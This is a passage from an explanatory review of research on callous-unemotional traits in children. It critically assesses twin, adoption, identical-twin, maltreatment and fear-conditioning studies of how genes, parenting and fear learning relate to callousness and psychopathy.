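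But this probably isn't the whole explanation. A general tendency to rate twins alike should also have affected the same teachers' ratings of impulsiveness, yet the shared environment accounted for only 9% there, which was not statistically significant. Perhaps teachers can see impulsiveness directly but have to guess at sympathy, and so rely more on their overall impression of the family. Or perhaps homes and preschools do affect how much sympathy five-year-olds show.

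*Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Development of Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* (Hung, Ganiban and Saudino, 2025) used caregivers' ratings of 310 twin pairs at ages three, four and five. Genes mostly explained how well children kept their rank relative to others, while the non-shared environment mostly explained how much each child's own level rose or fell. Hung and colleagues did not identify the shared environment as the main influence on either, but with 310 pairs they could have missed a modest effect.

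### Parents and teachers as raters

Parents see their children in more situations than teachers do, but teachers can compare each child with a whole class. In the British cohort at age seven, teachers' answers to the same seven questions were more consistent with one another (0.74, where 1 is perfect) than parents' answers were (0.56). Inconsistent answers make all twins look less alike, and twin analyses count this as an effect of the non-shared environment. Parents' ratings may therefore understate both genetic and shared environmental influences.

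Parents can also exaggerate the difference between fraternal twins, for example by thinking of one as the kind one and the other as the hard one. If they do this less with identical twins, heritability will look higher than it is. Ideally, several people would rate each twin, and someone would also observe the children. Agreement between the British papers is weaker evidence than it looks, since they all study one cohort, the Twins Early Development Study, and several rely on the same few questions.

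### Anxiety and the two variants

Twin studies can also test whether CU traits in anxious children (the secondary variant) are due less to genes and more to adversity. Humayun and colleagues were the first to test this, and they found little difference in group heritability, which was 0.75 for callous children without high anxiety and 0.66 for those with it. Only 119 of the selected children were in the anxious group, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

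Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, had far more data. They studied 1,196 American twins aged 6 to 11 from neighbourhoods with above-average poverty, and then 13,486 British seven-year-old twins, using a preregistered analysis plan. Their model let the size of genetic and environmental influences vary with the child's anxiety, instead of sorting children into two groups. In both cohorts, the non-shared environment had a greater influence on CU traits in more anxious children. Genetic influence was lower in more anxious children in both cohorts, but the decrease was statistically significant only in the British twins.

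Heritability can fall even if genetic influence doesn't. Suppose genetic and non-shared environmental influences each contribute 0.5 units of variation in calm children, so heritability is 0.5. If the non-shared contribution is twice as large in anxious children and the genetic contribution is the same, heritability in that group is one third.

The evidence that genes matter less in anxious children is rather weak. In the full model of the British data, which let all three influences vary with anxiety, genetic influence rose with anxiety. Tomlinson and colleagues think this reversal is a statistical artefact that arises because the shared environment has so little effect, and they may be right. They also describe the full model as fitting only slightly better than the simpler one they prefer. But it is more than 100 points better on the Akaike information criterion, a standard index of fit,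 and statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as substantial. The increase in non-shared environmental influence is better supported because it appeared in every British model and in the preferred American one.

It is still unclear what this non-shared influence consists of, and the researchers did not measure trauma. Tomlinson and Pezzoli, in *Understanding the nature and nurture of callous-unemotional traits*, suggest that one twin may suffer adversity that the other escapes, or that twins may differ in their sensitivity to stress. A violent father who affects both twins equally would not raise the non-shared figure, so the usual explanation of a cruel home fits only if the twins are treated differently or react differently. Measurement error is another possible explanation. Mothers reported both the anxiety and the callousness, and they may find it harder to judge whether an anxious child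 is cold or frightened.

### What the figures mean for one child and one home

Heritability describes differences within a population at a particular time, so a heritability of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of a particular boy's callousness is genetic. If every family in a town began to treat its children equally well, upbringing could no longer explain why some of them were more callous than others. Heritability would rise, although nobody's genes had changed. Similarly, a group heritability of 0.81 does not measure how much genes contributed to the callousness of any single child in the group. The boy who pushed his sister off a wall might owe his indifference mainly to his genes, mainly to a head injury, or to a combination that nobody could separate into percentages.

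Parenting can affect callous-unemotional traits even when the shared-environment estimate is small. Parents often treat two children differently, and any effects of that can count as non-shared. Some parenting may also affect only certain children. If warmth protects only those with a genetic risk, an ordinary twin model will count most of the benefit as genetic, because identical twins share both the risk and the warmth. A twin model could obscure a pattern like Kochanska's two routes to conscience in this way.

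Twin studies also cover only the range of homes in their samples. Humayun and colleagues suspect that very few of their twins had suffered severe abuse, and hardly any can have had a home designed to teach concern to a fearless child. Low estimates for the shared environment are therefore weak evidence of what extreme cruelty or unusually skilful care could do. Researchers have to measure parenting directly to find out, as Pezzoli and colleagues did in the study that *The Influence of Parenting on Callous-Unemotional Traits* discusses.

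The twin evidence offers some indirect support for the claim about ordinary upbringing. It makes it quite plausible that a child could be much more callous than his classmates without having had a worse home, but it cannot show that any particular callous child had an ordinary home.

### Treating identical twins alike

The twin method assumes that identical twins' environments are no more similar than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the trait. Critics have long objected that they are more similar, since parents may dress identical twins alike and the twins may spend more time together. How much this matters for CU traits is uncertain, but the heritability formula doubles any error in the identical twins' correlation. If 0.05 of their correlation of 0.73 in the invented example came from more similar treatment, the correct heritability would be 2 × (0.68 − 0.39), or 0.58 instead of 0.68.

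Genes may cause some of the similar treatment. If identical twins both get fewer smiles because they rarely smile back, and become colder as a result, the calculation counts the whole sequence as genetic because it began with something the twins inherited. This is defensible, but it means a "genetic" influence can pass through the parents' behaviour, and changing that behaviour might interrupt it. Because children can affect how their parents treat them, a correlation between harshness and callousness is also hard to interpret. As Takahashi and colleagues point out, parents may be harsher to the more callous of two identical twins because he was already more callous.

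### The search for individual genes

Viding's team concluded in 2005 that geneticists studying antisocial behaviour should concentrate on CU traits. Researchers soon began looking for the genes involved, and the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Identifying Genes Responsible for a Highly Heritable Aspect of Antisocial Behavior* describes one such project on seven-year-olds. But researchers have yet to find individual genes whose links to CU traits replicate well.

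This doesn't refute the twin estimates, which measure the combined effect of all the genes involved. If there are thousands, each may have far too small an effect to show up in the samples available. Takahashi and colleagues found that about 36% of the variation at age 16 came from genetic influences that had played no part at the earlier ages studied, so a study that mixes young children with teenagers may blur the effects it is looking for. Violations of the twin method's assumptions may also have made its estimates somewhat too high.

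No DNA test can identify the children who will grow up callous, because the genes involved are unknown, and such a test might not be very accurate even if they were known. Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, prefer to describe children as being at "developmental risk", because the traits can change during childhood and outcomes are uncertain. Twin studies also cannot show what callous children inherit, since high heritability is compatible with inherited fearlessness, a weak response to distress or little pleasure in company.

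## Adoption, identical-twin and maltreatment studies of upbringing

Twin studies can estimate how much genes matter without measuring what parents do. Researchers who want to know the effects of upbringing have to measure it. Those effects are also hard to separate from genetic ones, because most parents provide both the home and the genes.

Viding and Pingault (2016), in *Can Positive Parental Reinforcement Counter Genetic Risk for Callous-Unemotional Behavior?*, explain two ways a link between harsh parenting and callousness can mislead. A callous father may treat his son harshly and also pass on genes that make the boy callous. Harshness and callousness will then go together even if the harshness has no effect, which geneticists call a passive gene-environment correlation. Or the boy's inherited coldness may wear his parents down until they become harsh, which is an evocative correlation.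 Adoption at birth rules out the passive correlation, because the child doesn't get his genes from the people who raise him, but not the evocative one, since an adopted child can wear his parents down too.

### Praise in adoptive homes

Luke Hyde and colleagues published the best-known adoption study of callousness in 2016. It covers 561 American children, who all joined their adoptive families within 91 days of birth, half of them within two days. A few months after the birth, the biological mothers answered questions about their own antisocial behaviour, and the researchers scored the ten most serious items. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers filmed them tidying up with their adoptive mothers for three minutes and counted remarks such as "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers filled in a questionnaire that gave separate scores for CU behaviour, defiance and inattention.

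Adopted children whose biological mothers reported more severe antisocial behaviour scored higher for CU behaviour. The standardised coefficient was 0.16, so a child whose biological mother was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.16 standard deviations above average. The biological mothers' antisocial behaviour did not predict defiance or inattention. Praise from the adoptive mother predicted less CU behaviour (−0.19), even after controlling for how callous the child had seemed at 18 months, which makes it less likely that mothers were praising less because the child was already callous.

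Hyde's team also found a gene-environment interaction, in which inherited risk had less effect when adoptive mothers gave more praise. The biological mother's antisocial behaviour predicted the child's CU behaviour with a coefficient of 0.24 when the adoptive mother gave little praise and 0.01 when she gave a lot.

Viding and Pingault write that praise appeared to buffer the risk completely, but that reading relies heavily on two point estimates. The estimate for low praise was barely significant, and its 95% interval runs from almost no effect to about twice the estimate, so the true difference between low-praise and high-praise homes could be much smaller.

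There are other reasons for caution. The adoptive mother who gave the praise also rated the child, and a cheerful mother may both praise her child more and rate the child more favourably. Observers coded praise in only one of the study's two cohorts, 334 families. The biological mothers' influence may not be wholly genetic, because they also carried the children, although the analysis adjusted for complications and drug use in pregnancy. Few of the children had serious behaviour problems. Showing no guilt may also be normal for a two-year-old, though CU behaviour at this age did predict teachers' reports of bad behaviour at seven.

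The adoptive families were also unusually well off, with typical incomes above $100,000 a year. This limits what the study can show about poor or violent homes, but it also means that deprivation can't easily explain an inherited risk found in these families.

### Fearless toddlers

In a companion paper, *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous–unemotional behaviour*, Waller, Trentacosta and colleagues (2016) examined what the same 561 children might have inherited. They tested both parts of the STAR model, low fear and low affiliation. To measure fear, an experimenter showed each child, at 18 months, a scary toy dragon, and observers rated whether the child approached it, touched it or became upset.

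Biological mothers who described themselves as fearless tended to have children who were less afraid of the dragon, and those children had more CU behaviour nine months later. It is hard to tell how strong this indirect effect is, because the paper's estimate of 0.002 falls outside the reported interval of 0.003 to 0.050. The two are presumably on different scales.

The evidence on affiliation was more mixed. Children who showed their adoptive parents little affection at 18 months had more CU behaviour later, and so did children whose biological mothers reported little warmth towards others. But less warm mothers did not tend to have less affectionate children, so the study found no sign that the children had inherited this trait. Waller and colleagues suspect that their brief measure of affection was too crude, or that the adoptive parents had already changed how affectionate the children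 were.

The child's fearlessness predicted CU behaviour when the adoptive mother gave little praise (0.09) or an average amount (0.05), but not when she gave a lot (0.01). Praise did not weaken the link between the birth mother's fearlessness and the child's. So praised children seem to have inherited fearlessness as much as other children did, but their fearlessness was less likely to go with callousness. This fits Kochanska's finding that fearless toddlers developed a conscience through a good relationship with their mothers.

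This result comes from the same families and the same three minutes of tidying up, so it is not a second, independent confirmation that praise protects children. Of the four possible buffering effects of mothers' praise, it was the only one to reach significance, and fathers' praise had no such effect. Adding the interactions raised the share of variation the model explained from 34% to 36%.

Trentacosta, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Callous-Unemotional Behaviors and Harsh Parenting*, followed the children to 54 months and looked at harshness instead of praise. Among children at higher inherited risk, CU behaviour at 27 months predicted harsher treatment by the adoptive mother at 54 months, and harshness from the adoptive father at 27 months predicted more CU behaviour at 54 months. Neither link was reliable among children at lower risk. Children at higher inherited risk may therefore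 be treated more harshly partly because of how they behave, and may also be more easily harmed by that treatment.

It is unknown whether the benefits of early praise last. Viding and Pingault point out that environmental influences on conduct problems tend to be short-lived, and that new influences, such as friends and neighbourhoods, emerge as children grow up.

### When parents treat identical twins differently

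Comparing identical twins is another way to separate the effects of parenting from those of genes. If a mother shouts at one twin more than the other, and the one she shouts at more becomes colder, genes can't explain the difference because the twins share them. But the mother may shout at that twin more because he was already colder.

In 2009, Viding and colleagues used this method on 2,254 pairs of British twins. Parents reported how often they disciplined each twin at age seven by smacking or restraining, shouting, ignoring misbehaviour, sending the child to their room or withdrawing privileges. The table shows how strongly differences in discipline were associated with differences in the twins' behaviour. The last column gives standardised regression coefficients and the others give correlations.

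| Behaviour and who rated it | Age 7 | Age 12 | Age 12, allowing for behaviour at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct problems, parents | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Conduct problems, teachers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| CU traits, parents | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| CU traits, teachers | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The twin who was disciplined more harshly at seven had slightly more conduct problems at twelve, even after accounting for behaviour at seven, but was not reliably more callous. The researchers concluded that harsh discipline may cause conduct problems but probably not callous-unemotional traits.

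The parents' ratings support that contrast fairly well, but the teachers' ratings hardly support it. With this many twins, each coefficient has a margin of error of about 0.04, so 0.07 and 0.03 are too close to tell apart.

Difference scores are also noisy. The teachers' CU ratings at twelve had an internal consistency of 0.71, and the twins' scores correlated at 0.56. The standard formula gives the difference between twins a reliability of (0.71 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.34, assuming that errors in rating the two twins are unrelated. Roughly two thirds of the variation would then be error, which helps explain why the numbers are so small. It doesn't explain why discipline predicted conduct problems better than CU traits, because twin differences in the teachers' conduct ratings have an even lower reliability by the same formula, about 0.18.

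A later American study seems to contradict the British one. Waller, Hyde and Alexandra Burt compared 227 pairs of identical twins aged 6 to 11, according to the University of Michigan's *Antisocial behaviors in children linked to parenting*. Parents rated how harsh and loving they were with each twin, including whether they often lost their temper, and mothers rated the twins' behaviour. The twin who got harsher treatment and less warmth tended to be more aggressive and callous. Hyde says the study "convincingly shows" that parenting contributes to CU traits.

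That seems too confident. The American comparison is closest to the "Age 7" column of the British table, where parents who disciplined one twin more also rated that twin as more callous (a correlation of 0.27). When teachers rated the twins' callousness instead, the correlation fell to 0.07. Children may behave differently at school, but a mother who is fed up with one twin is also likely to report both losing her temper with him and finding him cold. The American study had only parents' reports. The British result also faded over five years, and the American study compared twins at only one age, so it can't show whether its result would fade too.

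*Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* followed up the same American twins as teenagers. It reports that differences in parenting were still associated with differences in CU traits when the same person rated both. The association was weaker for warmth and was not significant in fathers' reports.

### Why the designs disagree

By far the largest of these studies found that negative parenting had only a small influence on children's CU traits. In *Reciprocal Effects Between Negative Parenting and Children’s Callous-Unemotional Traits*, Pezzoli, Pingault and colleagues (2024) analysed 9,260 British twin pairs between the ages of 7 and 12. They tested whether negative parenting predicted later CU traits after accounting for earlier CU traits, and did the same for the effect of CU traits on later parenting, which was also small.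 They then used the twin comparison to divide each link into genetic and environmental parts. Most of the influence of negative parenting on CU traits reflected genes and the shared environment.

The shared-environment component helps reconcile the studies. A father who shouts at both twins equally may harm both, but a study of the differences between them would not detect that harm. The British difference study could therefore find almost no effect even if harsh homes make children somewhat more callous. The two British studies use the same cohort, however, so they are not independent evidence that parenting matters little.

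The studies also measured different kinds of parenting. Pezzoli and colleagues measured harsh discipline and negative feelings, such as anger and frustration with the child, while the adoption study measured praise. *The Influence of Parenting on Callous-Unemotional Traits*, an editorial on the British results, argues that warmth may be the aspect of parenting that matters for CU traits. It cites a study of arrested teenagers in which a lack of parental warmth went with CU traits, whereas hostility went with antisocial behaviour. This is plausible, but the editorial also cites a five-year study of arrested boys in which CU traits predicted falling warmth and warmth did not predict falling CU traits. By adolescence, a lack of warmth may be more a result of callousness than a cause of it.

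The age at which a child receives warmth may therefore matter as much as the warmth itself. The adoption study measured praise at 18 months, before most children have much of a conscience, and the British studies began at seven. On present evidence, early warmth seems more likely than later discipline to have a real effect. But none of these studies combines observed warmth in the early years, a control for genes, and later ratings of callousness by someone other than the parent.

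### Abuse and neglect

Maltreatment is far more severe than ordinary variation in how much parents praise or shout. Todorov, Devine and De Brito (2023), in *Association between childhood maltreatment and callous-unemotional traits in youth*, pooled 29 studies of 9,894 young people and found a correlation of 0.19 between maltreatment and CU traits, or 0.23 after correcting for unreliable measures. Neglect was about as strongly related to CU traits as physical or emotional abuse was, but sexual abuse was not significantly related to them.

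With a correlation of this size, many callous children could have had no maltreatment. If half the children in a group had been maltreated and half scored above the median for CU traits, a correlation of 0.2 would put about 60% of the maltreated children and about 40% of the others in the higher-scoring half.

It is also unclear how much of the correlation is causal. Only one of the 29 studies followed young people over time, and most relied on what participants remembered and chose to report. Parents who neglect their children may be callous themselves and pass on the relevant genes. 24 of the studies used clinical or correctional samples, in which the correlation was stronger than in community samples.

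On the usual account, maltreatment should matter mainly for the anxious, secondary variant. The pooled studies give this some support, since the correlation was stronger in samples with higher average anxiety, but only 11 of them reported anxiety scores. Many of the others used maltreatment to decide who counted as secondary, so they cannot show whether secondary cases suffer more maltreatment.

Todorov, Kohls and colleagues (2024), in *Maltreatment and parenting in youth with primary and secondary callous‐unemotional traits*, avoided this circularity by separating the variants by anxiety alone. Their European sample contained 885 young people with conduct disorder or milder symptoms of it, and 946 typically developing ones, aged 9 to 18. Young people with either variant reported more abuse and neglect than the typical group, with no significant difference between the variants. They also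 did not report significantly more maltreatment than other young people with conduct disorder, so maltreatment may be related more to misconduct than to callousness.

The comparison between variants is weak because only 62 primary and 42 secondary cases had answered the maltreatment questions, so the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation. The secondary group did average somewhat higher for physical abuse (7.4 against 6.6), as the usual account predicts. The comparison with typical young people is a bigger problem for the idea that primary cases come from ordinary homes. Primary cases averaged 11.9 for emotional neglect, within the range that the researchers call moderate to severe, while typical young people averaged 8.0.

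### Which children the phrase fits

These averages don't describe every home. The lowest possible score for physical abuse is 5, and the primary group's mean was 1.6 points above it, so at least 47% of the group must have scored below 8, where the researchers' moderate-to-severe range begins. The parenting scores also overlap a good deal, and if they are roughly bell-shaped, about a third of the primary cases got more praise and affection than the typical average. The real figure may be higher, because the researchers used the more negative answer when parent and child disagreed.

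Some severely callous teenagers probably did have ordinary homes, but nobody knows how many. A boy whose parents never hit him may still have been neglected, and he may remember his childhood as colder than it was. Low anxiety doesn't show which teenagers had ordinary homes, since the low-anxiety group reported about as much neglect as the anxious one.

"Despite ordinary upbringing" best fits the fearless toddlers in the adoption study. They grew up in comfortable homes with parents who had made some effort to adopt them, and fearlessness still predicted more CU behaviour when the adoptive mother gave an average amount of praise. But these were mostly small differences among toddlers without serious problems, few of whom are likely to become psychopathic adults. Upbringing also made a difference, because fearlessness did not predict CU behaviour when mothers gave a lot of praise. An average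 upbringing may therefore have given the fearless toddlers less than they needed.

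## Laboratory experiments on fear and punishment learning

The toddlers who walked up to the toy dragon were unafraid of one frightening object, whereas Lykken's theory is about learned fear. It predicts that psychopathic people will not learn to fear a signal even when punishment has followed it many times. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested this prediction with electric shocks, loud noises and small losses of money.

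### One trial of fear conditioning

Fear conditioning means learning to respond with fear to a signal that has been followed by something unpleasant. In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013) ran a typical fear conditioning experiment with 14 violent or sexual offenders in German secure hospitals. Each man first chose a shock strength that he rated 8 out of 10 for unpleasantness. He then watched a screen while wearing shock electrodes on his right thumb and sensors on two fingers of his left hand. The sensors measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats.

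In each trial, the participant sees a man's neutral face for five seconds and may receive a half-second shock four seconds after the face appears. The researchers measure the participant's sweating between the first and fourth seconds, before any shock, so they record his response to the warning and not to the pain.

During the learning phase, the man sees two faces, 32 times each. A shock follows one face half the time and never follows the other, but nobody tells him this. If he comes to sweat more at the face paired with shocks, he has presumably learned to fear it. He also rates how likely a shock is to follow each face, which shows what he knows about the pairing.

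Sweating is an imperfect measure of fear. As *In the Blink of an Eye* explains, skin conductance reflects how aroused someone is but not whether the feeling is pleasant, so an excited person may sweat as much as a frightened one.

### Knowing that a shock is coming

The German offenders knew which face meant a shock and rated the two faces clearly differently, but their skin responses to the faces did not differ reliably. They resemble the boy who can say that pushing people off walls is wrong but does not mind having done it, although in the experiment the harm was to the offenders themselves.

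This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because only 11 men had usable skin data, and a study that small can easily miss a real response. The study also had no comparison group, so Veit and colleagues rely on earlier experiments in which other people did learn to fear the same faces. In one of these, published in 2005, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues found that ordinary men acquired the fear response and psychopathic men did not. The two studies are not fully independent, because Veit and Birbaumer worked on both.

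Among the 11 men, those with higher PCL-R scores differed less in their responses to the two faces during the first half of the learning phase (correlation −0.76). With so few men, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.29 to −0.93. In the second half, the correlation was −0.28 and not significant. The men rated highest for coldness and lack of remorse also described the shock face as more unpleasant than the safe one, although their skin responses to the two faces barely differed. Veit and colleagues suggest that these men were either imitating a normal reaction or judging the face without feeling much about it.

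Lykken's 1957 buzzer experiment had a similar result, and both results fit his theory. The German result is harder to reconcile with Newman's theory that psychopathic people overlook threats while they are busy with something else, because the men had only the face to look at.

### Three-year-olds in Mauritius

Yu Gao, Adrian Raine and colleagues (2010) examined whether weak fear comes before crime, which experiments on convicted adults cannot show. *Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime* reports their results from a cohort of 1,795 children in Mauritius. The researchers measured the children's skin responses at age three to see how well they had learned that a signal meant an unpleasant noise. Twenty years later, 137 of them had criminal records. The researchers compared each offender with two people of the same sex, ethnic group and level of social adversity who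 had no record. On average, the future offenders had shown significantly weaker fear conditioning at three.

The matching makes poverty an unlikely explanation for the difference. But weak conditioning would not reliably identify future criminals. Gao told ABC News, in *'Fearless' 3-Year-Olds Might Be Tomorrow's Criminals* (2009), that many people with weak conditioning do not offend and that some offenders had conditioned normally.

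The outcome was also crime rather than psychopathy. According to ABC News, the offences involved property, drugs, violence and driving, and all but six of the offenders were male. People commit such crimes for many reasons, and nobody had measured how much these offenders cared about others. *Reduced Electrodermal Fear Conditioning from Ages 3 to 8 Years* (Gao, Raine and colleagues, 2009) links weak conditioning to aggression at eight, but aggressive children are not necessarily callous.

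It is also unclear what the three-year-olds had failed to learn. An adult can say which face he expects a shock to follow, but a three-year-old can't reliably report what he expects. Some of the children may have noticed that the noise followed the signal but felt no fear, as Lykken would expect, while others may not have noticed the connection.

### Psychopathic prisoners who did learn fear

The clearest challenge to Lykken comes from a study in a Wisconsin prison. In *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, Douglas Schultz and colleagues compared 19 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with 31 who scored 20 or less. While in a brain scanner, the men saw two abstract patterns, one of which always ended with a shock to the ankle, and rated how strongly they expected a shock.

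As in Germany, the psychopathic men knew when to expect one. This time the groups' skin responses did not differ overall. The psychopathic group showed a larger difference between the two patterns in the left amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about threats. A simple version of Lykken's theory would predict a smaller difference. The comparison is a little odd, because the other prisoners showed no significant amygdala difference.

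The researchers then divided the psychopathic men by anxiety. The ten low-anxiety men, whom Lykken's theory should fit best, had stronger skin responses than the nine anxious men. Schultz's team suggests that earlier reports of fearless psychopaths may have come mainly from the anxious, secondary kind. That would reverse the usual account, but the difference between the two groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.068), and the comparison included only 19 men. The study does show that some men with very high PCL-R scores can learn to fear a warning signal, so a general inability to do so can't explain every case.

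### Directing attention to the threat

Newman's theory could explain these conflicting results. The Wisconsin prisoners had to keep saying whether they expected a shock, so their task required them to pay attention to the threat. Newman would expect them to respond normally under those conditions.

*Attention moderates the fearlessness of psychopathic offenders* (Newman, Curtin and colleagues, 2010) measured prisoners' fear using the startle reflex. People blink harder at a sudden noise when they are afraid and less hard when they are enjoying themselves, so startle, unlike sweating, can distinguish fear from excitement. The researchers told prisoners which signals might come before a shock. Psychopathic prisoners showed a normal increase in startle when the task required them to attend to those signals, but a smaller increase than other prisoners when it required them to attend to something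 else.

Arielle Baskin-Sommers, John Curtin and Newman then tested 87 prisoners in *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (2011). The four conditions varied what the prisoners had to attend to and whether the threat signal came early or late. The fear deficit appeared in only one condition, when the prisoners were already concentrating on something else before the threat appeared. This suggests that psychopathic people can respond to a threat but are unusually good at ignoring it once they have started on another task.

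These experiments are the strongest evidence against a general lack of fear, because the same kind of threat produced a normal response in one condition and a weak one in another. Lykken could reply that strong fear ought to interrupt a busy person, so fear that never does may be weak. But he would then have to explain why the prisoners' startle was normal when they attended to the threat.

Newman's theory also leaves some results unexplained. The German offenders responded weakly even though they had no competing task, and the anxious psychopathic men in Schultz's study responded weakly to a pattern in the middle of the screen. The results may differ because the studies used different tasks and measures.

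Startle can also be low for reasons unrelated to threat. *Facial Expression Recognition, Fear Conditioning, and Startle Modulation in Female Subjects* reports that girls with conduct disorder startled less than other girls while viewing every type of picture, including pleasant ones. Their startle still varied with the type of picture, so the overall difference does not show a specific lack of fear.

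### Learning from losses

Passive-avoidance tasks test whether people learn to withhold a response that has been punished. They measure behavior because a person can feel afraid and still repeat what got him punished. In a typical version, numbers appear on a screen one at a time, and the player has to learn which ones win money and which ones lose it when he presses a button. Continuing to press for a losing number is a failure of passive avoidance, while failing to press for a winning number is a different mistake that doesn't involve ignoring punishment.

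In Lykken's 1957 study, participants had to learn a long sequence of lever presses, and some of the wrong levers gave a shock. The psychopathic participants learned the sequence about as well as the others did, but they were worse at learning to avoid the levers that gave shocks.

In 1986, Newman and David Kosson found that psychopathic prisoners pressed for losing numbers more often than other prisoners when they could also win money, but did as well as the others when they only had to avoid losses. This favours Newman's theory, because people who could not learn from punishment should have done badly both times. In 2004, Blair and colleagues found that psychopathic people's choices varied with the size of the reward but not the size of the punishment, which looks more like a problem with punishment itself.

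In reversal tasks, a player learns that one picture usually wins and another usually loses, and then the two swap without warning. In 2006, Salima Budhani and colleagues found that psychopathic adults learned the original rule normally but made more mistakes after the swap. Budhani and Blair had reported a similar difficulty in children with psychopathic traits the year before, mainly when the change was hard to notice. A child whose parents punish something one week and let it pass the next also has to work out the rule from an unreliable pattern.

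The number of mistakes doesn't show what caused them, so researchers fit computational models to people's choices. In the simplest of these, a player has an expectation about each option and revises it after every outcome:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

Suppose an option always loses one point and the player starts with an expectation of 0. The invented figures below compare an ordinary learner, a slow learner and an insensitive learner. The slow learner revises his expectations too little. The insensitive learner revises them at the normal rate, but losing one point matters to him only as much as losing 0.3 points would matter to the ordinary learner.

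| Learner | Learning rate | How much a loss counts | Expectation after 3 losses | Expectation after 20 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 1 | −0.88 | −1.00 |
| Slow | 0.1 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.88 |
| Insensitive | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.26 | −0.30 |

After three losses, the slow learner and the insensitive learner look the same. After twenty, the slow learner has almost caught up, while the insensitive one still hardly minds losing. An adult who stopped after three attempts could not tell which child needed more practice and which needed a different incentive. A third kind of player might know that an option loses and press anyway because he responds to every option.

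Erik Elster and colleagues applied models like this in 2024 to 92 young people with conduct disorder and 130 without. Those with conduct disorder had a lower learning rate for punishment but learned normally from reward, so in the models their mistakes came from slow learning from punishment rather than an excessive attraction to reward. But among the young people with conduct disorder, the learning rate for punishment was unrelated to CU traits.

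If that result holds up, it is a problem for Lykken's theory. Trouble learning from punishment may help explain why some children keep misbehaving, without explaining why only some of these children don't care about the people they hurt.

### Detecting a threat and feeling afraid

Researchers in these studies have used the word "fear" for different things. Centifanti, Gillespie and Thomson (2021), in *Skin Conductance Responses to a Discrete Threat in Virtual Reality*, point out that some studies ask people how afraid they feel, some test whether they can recognise fear in others, and some measure whether they learn to associate a signal with a threat. A person might do badly on one of these and normally on the rest.

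In a 2016 review, Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Berend Bulten and Inti Brazil distinguished detecting and responding to a threat, which can happen automatically, from the conscious experience of being afraid. They found evidence that psychopathic people are worse at detecting and responding to threats, but much weaker evidence that they feel less fear. The sweating and startle experiments therefore don't justify the popular description of psychopaths as people who do not know what fear is. Marsh's bank robber, who could not understand why the tellers were shaking, may have been unusual even among psychopathic people.

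Some psychopathic people may react to threats but enjoy the feeling. In *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, Schneider, Hofmann and Mokros (2025) asked 211 volunteers to respond to frightening and pleasant pictures by making approach or avoidance movements. People who reported more manipulative and callous traits were somewhat quicker to approach the frightening pictures (a correlation of −0.20 with response time) and rated them more favourably (a correlation of 0.37).

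The average rating of the frightening pictures was 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a more favourable rating usually meant that someone disliked them a little less, and "enjoyment" is too strong a word for this result. A picture on a home computer also poses no real danger. The callous offenders in Germany, who could receive a real shock, rated the face that predicted it as more unpleasant.

### Fearlessness and callousness are different traits

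Most of these experiments compare people by their total psychopathy score, which makes it hard to tell which trait is associated with a weak response. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, a review of studies of male offenders, links weak responses to the emotional and interpersonal traits of Factor 1. But Factor 1 includes charm and self-assurance as well as lack of remorse, and self-assured people are not necessarily callous.

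In *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*, Bertoldi, Patrick and colleagues (2025) measured these traits separately in 1,082 children aged nine and ten. Parents rated the children for boldness (confident, venturesome and not anxious), meanness (close to CU traits) and lack of restraint. The children watched numbers count down from 12 to 0, and the researchers had told them that a very loud burst of noise would come at zero. Because the children knew what would happen, the task tests how people wait for something unpleasant, not whether they learn to fear it.

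Parents rated children who sweated less during the countdown as slightly bolder, but no meaner or less restrained. Five years later, parents rated children who had reacted less to the noise itself as slightly bolder, but no meaner. When the teenagers rated themselves, however, those who had sweated less during the countdown reported being slightly meaner, and boldness was linked only to their reaction to the first burst of noise.

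Boldness was the most consistent correlate of low skin response, but all the correlations were tiny. Skin response had a correlation of −0.07 with parents' ratings of boldness at nine and ten, and so accounted for about half of one per cent of the differences in boldness. The children were twins and triplets, but the reported tests appear to treat them as unrelated, which would make the results look somewhat more certain than they are. The correlation between boldness and meanness may be more useful for the question of concern. It was only −0.03 at nine and ten, so a child's boldness was almost no guide to whether he was mean.

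Other studies of young people are less consistent. Centifanti and colleagues list several that linked low skin responses to manipulativeness in boys but not to callousness, and one of young offenders that linked callousness to smaller responses before an unannounced noise. In their own study, 75 pupils at schools for children with behavioural difficulties rode a virtual rollercoaster. Callousness had little direct relationship with sweating at the first drop. Among pupils who sweated little, but not among the others, those with lower anxiety were more callous. This may mean that low fear matters mainly in combination with something else.

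Gao and Raine (2024), in *Primary and Secondary Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits in Community Youths*, used the countdown to compare 13 callous teenagers with low anxiety, 16 callous teenagers with high anxiety and a comparison group of 16 who were neither callous nor anxious. The three groups' skin responses did not differ significantly, though the low-anxiety callous group averaged lowest. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference. Just before the noise, the low-anxiety callous group's heart rate was slightly below its resting level, while the comparison group's had risen by almost four beats a minute. The researchers had predicted a larger rise in the low-anxiety callous group. They suggest that slowing the heart may soften the impact of punishment, but they proposed this after seeing the result, so another study needs to test it.

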